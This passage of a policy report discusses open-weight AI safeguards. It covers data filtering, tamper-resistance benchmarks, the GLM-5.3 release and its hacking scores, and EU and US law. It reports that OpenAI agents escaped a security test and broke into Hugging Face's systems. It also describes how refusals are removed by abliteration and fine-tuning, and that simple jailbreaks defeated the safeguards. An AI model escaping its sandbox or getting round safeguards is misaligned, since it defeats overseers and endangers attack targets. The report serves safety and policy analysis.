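The Deep Ignorance models were small and trained only until the unfiltered version reached 50 per cent on the original WMDP-Bio test. They had no chat training and were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. A larger model may learn more from the few relevant documents a filter misses, so the results may not apply to the most capable models.

Filtering was less encouraging in OpenAI's gpt-oss, a much larger model. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text from its pretraining data and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After both were trained to stop refusing, they did about equally well on biology tests. The result shows that this filter had little effect, but a stricter one might have worked. Halving a dataset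 is much milder than trying to remove a subject, since many of the deleted facts will also appear in the half that remains.

Stricter filters have drawbacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists expense, classification errors and damage to dataset quality, and notes that filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses one source of error. Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so deleting whole documents also removes useful material. Filtering individual tokens could preserve more of it.

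#### New results from 2026

Researchers disagree more about filtering now than they did in 2025. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI described it as one of the most durable defences, though they recommended combining it with others. A month earlier, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) had reported that later training could reverse its effects relatively easily. That study used models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, so its result may not apply to chatbots.

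*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenges the Deep Ignorance results more directly. It retested the models and found that the filtered model's measured advantage could vanish or even reverse. Its training runs were far shorter than the original 10,000 steps, so the two sets of results are hard to compare, but the retests do show that a lack of information at release does not guarantee slow relearning. However, the attacks supplied the missing biology, which a refusal-filtered dataset does not, so filtering pretraining data remains useful against people who only strip the model's refusals.

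Filtering could also become stronger. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated normal pretraining on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much later training on medical papers as a model that had only been filtered. The experiment was even smaller than Deep Ignorance, and nobody appears to have repeated it with a large chat model.

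### Training meant to make refusals harder to remove

A developer must plan filtering before pretraining and may have to start pretraining again if the filter fails. Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a model that already exists. During training, one such method, TAR, simulates attempts to remove the safeguards and adjusts the model's parameters to make such attempts less effective.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026), a paper on why these defences erode under continued training, assumes that an attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still generally capable. A defence can therefore succeed either by preserving the refusals or by making the model lose its fluency or usefulness when somebody removes them.

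Developers of these methods have often reported that they withstand training on thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers tested the methods, the best withstood only several hundred training steps. Someone who can run a few hundred steps can usually run a few thousand, so the extra work may be small.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared these defences under the same conditions. They tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added protection. After each attempt to weaken the safeguards, they scored the model's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. To exclude models that had broken, they counted only attempts that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth.

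Every model exceeded 0.74 in at least one attempt. The unprotected Llama model reached 0.88, and TAR reduced this by 0.12, the clearest improvement among the five protected versions. But even before any tampering, TAR lowered the model's score on the general test from about 45 to 18 per cent, a loss few developers would accept for a modest gain in protection. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

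Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, and none reliably withstood the full-strength attacks. Some did better against a weaker attack with less training and very little harmful data. Once tuned, Booster reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Another defence made the Llama model somewhat safer after training on harmless data. These methods may therefore help people who weaken safeguards by accident, but they offer little protection against someone determined to remove them.

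Most of these tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In preliminary tests without added defences, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as vulnerable. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models, so the failure of these methods matters more for those models.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes protecting a small, safety-critical part of the model, for example by encrypting it, while letting users train the rest. The paper excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, reasoning that this would cost much more than ordinary training. The expense might deter most individuals, but one skilled team could cover it and upload the altered model for anyone to download.

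## The release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a coding model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Z.ai let selected security partners test it first and published the weights about two weeks later, so anyone could download a copy. In September outside testers confirmed that the model was good at hacking, and Anthropic reported that its safeguards were easy to get around.

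### The two-week delay

Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had released in June. In its Hugging Face model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company attributes every improvement to post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately had the model practise finding vulnerabilities, so the company is only partly right to call the model's hacking ability "emergent" because it grew faster than expected. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the surprise was how much better the model also became at exploiting vulnerabilities.

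Z.ai's own figures show the difference between the two skills:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% (Anthropic's Fable 5) |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% (Fable 5) |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 293 (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) |

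GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is too small to be meaningful because Z.ai ran each of the 1,507 tasks only once. On the two exploitation tests, GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's results but remained well behind the best closed models.

Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai would use the two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying an open release. He took this as a sign that risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated.

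The exact release date is uncertain. *GLM-5.3*, a blog post by the Italian company noze, gives 25 August, which is when Z.ai created the repository on Hugging Face. The repository may have opened to the public later.

#### The licence

Reports disagree about the full GLM-5.3's licence, probably because GLM-5.2 and a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, both use the permissive MIT licence. The full model does not use MIT, and Z.ai's repository record, *GLM-5.3*, lists its licence as "other", with the name "glm-5.3".

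According to noze, the text follows the MIT licence almost word for word and adds one condition. A company that sells access to models as a service and whose group revenue exceeds 10 billion dollars over twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review involves.

This condition gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies but none over hobbyists or criminals. The licence expressly allows fine-tuning and derivative models, so it does not stop anyone from removing GLM-5.3's refusals and sharing the result.

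### Which safeguards survive a download

Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive security functions for verified users.

Screening and monitoring depend on software that runs alongside the model, and people who download the weights can leave it out. Z.ai also cannot verify users who run the model on their own machines, and the repository does not require people to accept conditions before downloading. The trained refusals are the only safeguard built into the weights. Abliteration and fine-tuning on refusal-filtered datasets remove these refusals.

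The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same distinction in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the published model.

Reserving functions for verified users could still have helped if Z.ai had removed the corresponding skills from the public version, but there is no sign that it did. The model card lists the same exploitation scores as the announcement, and later tests of the released model found strong hacking skills. The card gives no figures for how often the model refuses malicious requests.

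The model's size may have been a greater obstacle to casual misuse. Its 753 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes, and even a copy compressed to 4 bits per parameter needs about 380 gigabytes, far more memory than a home computer has, though an organised group could rent the hardware. Flash has 321 billion parameters, and noze found on 2 September that it had been downloaded 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model. The full model's card gives no hacking scores for Flash, so Flash's higher download count does not show how widely the most dangerous skills spread.

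### What outside testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) quote CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which published their own assessment on 29 September.

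Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April and offered only to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026) gives the main figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. On ExploitBench, the models had to build complete attacks on known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second test, on 100 tasks involving open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 per cent of cases, Mythos Preview in 6 per cent and GLM-5.2 in none.

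Z.ai's much higher ExploitBench score of 54.4 per cent does not contradict Anthropic's result. Z.ai gave credit for partial progress and combined what the model achieved over several runs, while Anthropic's figure counts only complete attacks.

One Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This was only one trial, but it was closer to real hacking than a test on known flaws.

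#### The safeguards

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments see open ones as dangerous. CAISI and others independently support its conclusion about GLM-5.3's hacking ability, but someone else still needs to repeat the test that produced the 64 to 100 per cent range. The comparison with Claude partly reflects extra protections that Anthropic can run on its own servers.

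#### Other tests

The security research firm Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. Completing a scenario once does not show that the model is reliable, but an attacker who can keep retrying may need only one success.

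Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the institute found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, in line with Z.ai's results.

Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 came about two months after a more reassuring test in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking skills before Moonshot published its weights, for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to the newsletter *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The newsletter suggested that the alarm over open models might exceed the threat.

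The best closed models were still far ahead. With their safeguards off, they averaged 20 such successes on the 41 tasks in the July test. GLM-5.3 had 50 successes in 410 attempts, or about five for every 41. This comparison assumes that both tests counted success in the same way.

### Four to seven months behind

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. Its tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

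AISI estimates the gap by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as the new open one, then counting the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a technically minded novice to work for an expert, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

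AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. The simulations also have no defenders trying to stop the attack, so they cannot show how a model would fare against a well-protected company. AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

A full run of the network attack cost about 85 dollars with either Claude model, an estimated 46 dollars with GLM-5.2, and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. V4-Pro did not get as far, but at that price an attacker could try many more times.

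AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would soon match the sudden improvement that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown in April. If Anthropic's tests are representative, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced it, at the short end of AISI's range. But those tests focused on writing exploits, and Mythos Preview may have kept a larger lead in other parts of an attack.

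### Judging the model without its refusals

Wallace and colleagues objected, in the case of gpt-oss, that refusal rates show little about an altered model, and the same objection applies to GLM-5.3. The model already had the skills its testers measured, so training on a public dataset of ordinary requests and answers could be enough to expose those skills.

Anthropic's safeguard test measured whether people could get past the safeguards of the model as published, not whether they could remove them, so even a perfect score would have given Z.ai little information about the model after release. NIST (2026) drew this distinction in its July assessment of GLM-5.2, which seemed harder to manipulate with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. NIST added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists prompts. Vonk estimates that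 removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about 1,200 dollars. Somebody had already removed them by early October, when Hugging Face took down an abliterated version of the model.

A developer therefore has to consider what a model could do if it never refused. Z.ai's exploitation scores are partial evidence of this, because a model that refuses an exploitation task scores nothing on it. The scores may still understate what the model could do, since an attacker could train it further on hacking. OpenAI tested the effect of such training before releasing gpt-oss, but Z.ai reports no comparable test in its model card.

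Z.ai kept the same base model for GLM-5.3, so testing only that base model would have missed the improvement in GLM-5.3's skills. Even a developer that had filtered its pretraining data would need to test the model again after post-training and consider what it learned there.

#### What the delay could achieve

Delaying a release gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers can use the model to look for them. According to Axios, Z.ai says its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws by the day of the announcement, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity. Some were in Linux and other widely used software. Once the model is public, each fix still protects the people who have installed it.

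Two weeks is a short time for this work, because software maintainers have to confirm each flaw and write and test a fix, and then users have to update. Anthropic says the defenders it gave access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the months before similarly capable models appeared. They had a longer head start because Anthropic kept the model closed.

If open models follow closed ones by four to seven months, defenders who watch the best closed models have that long to prepare, and a two-week delay like Z.ai's adds little. CAISI and Anthropic both published their assessments after the release, too late to affect it.

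### The argument over releasing the weights

#### The case for release

Z.ai argues that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should also have access to powerful defensive tools, and that a few closed companies should not control those tools. Its announcement included Open Source Shield, a programme that audits selected projects and gives defenders access to the model.

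In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on leading closed American models made them decline to help.

Companies with closed models can respond by giving verified defenders a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos. This works best for organisations that already have access when an attack begins. A small team without access may have to wait for approval during an emergency, but it can use an open-weight model as soon as it has the hardware.

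Open models also benefit research. AISI warns about their risks but depends on them for some of its safety work, because certain experiments require access to the parameters. DeepLearning.AI similarly welcomes open releases in its newsletter because they let everyone study and modify the models. A less capable model would do for many experiments, but researchers studying the newest abilities need models that have them.

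DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that government restrictions on access make open models more attractive. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. Vonk argues that open models also appeal to individuals, because nobody can take away a model on your own machine, raise its price or quietly change it. He recognises that this permanence is also why GLM-5.3 is worrying.

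#### The case for restraint

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 on 17 August by warning that open models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic likewise judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious actors, though they accept that defenders benefit too. Both companies sell closed models. OpenAI was also in an awkward position because its own agents, whose weights had not been published, had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier.

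Competitors are not the only ones concerned. AISI says the open release of a highly capable hacking model creates a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse. Saxe had already argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the open predecessor mattered more than Anthropic's restricted model. He describes criminals supervising teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in, using models they run privately, where no provider can see what they are doing.

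Axios reports that, in the week of Z.ai's announcement, researchers at the security company Dream described an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. The report does not identify the models involved or show that the attack would have failed without them.

#### Where the two sides differ

The disagreement depends partly on whether restraint by one developer would change much. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by traeai, called GLM-5.3 another step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong hacking abilities. If he is right, withholding the model would mainly have delayed the problem until another developer released an equally capable one. But Kimi K3, the best-known open alternative, scored only 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, so GLM-5.3 made a considerable difference when it appeared.

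Delaying the release helps more if defenders use the time well. Three more months could matter a great deal to a hospital that is replacing old software, but hardly at all to one that never updates. The case for release is strongest for defenders who would otherwise have no capable model, and weaker for well-funded companies that already have access to closed ones. Z.ai could have served both groups through its partner programme for longer before publishing the weights, but researchers who need them and users who want independence from any provider would have had to wait.

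### What the law requires

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to a company outside Europe if it makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, even for free. Providers must prepare technical documentation, help companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A genuinely open-source model is exempt from the first two duties, unless it poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

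GLM-5.3 may not qualify for that exemption. The European Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that restrictions triggered by a user's scale usually disqualify a licence, and Z.ai's special condition for companies above 10 billion dollars appears to be such a restriction. Flash, which has an MIT licence, is more likely to qualify.

Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties, and openness does not excuse them. They must test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, then assess and reduce its serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per active parameter for each training token. GLM-5.3 has 40 billion parameters active at a time, so the number of tokens *D* needed to reach the threshold is

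$$D = \frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 40 \times 10^{9}} \approx 42 \times 10^{12}$$

or about 42 trillion. A model like this could stay below the threshold and still be one of the best open-weight hackers in the world. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its capabilities, so a low figure does not settle the matter.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and to order them to withdraw a model. It could order Z.ai to close its own download page, but existing copies would still work.

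Most people who strip refusals from a model fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The 1,200 dollars that Vonk mentions might rent a fast chip for 600 hours, enough for roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, which is less than a thousandth of the threshold. Because the threshold is based on computing, removing refusals can greatly change a model's behaviour without reaching it.

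Anyone whose changes exceed the threshold has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. Other rules still apply to smaller changes. Breaking into a computer is a crime whichever model is used, and companies that build a product on a modified model may have separate obligations under the AI Act.

#### The United States

American policy in 2026 has concentrated on the most capable models from American companies. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licence requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models. Lawfare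 concludes that the result works like a licensing system.

None of this required Z.ai to show GLM-5.3 to the American government before publishing it. Export controls also don't suit open weights well, because US rules have generally exempted software that anyone can already download. When GLM-5.3 came out, Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models.

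California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, whether or not they release weights. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those the developer uses for later modifications. That threshold is ten times the EU's. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals uses far less computing, and no federal statute appears to forbid the removal.
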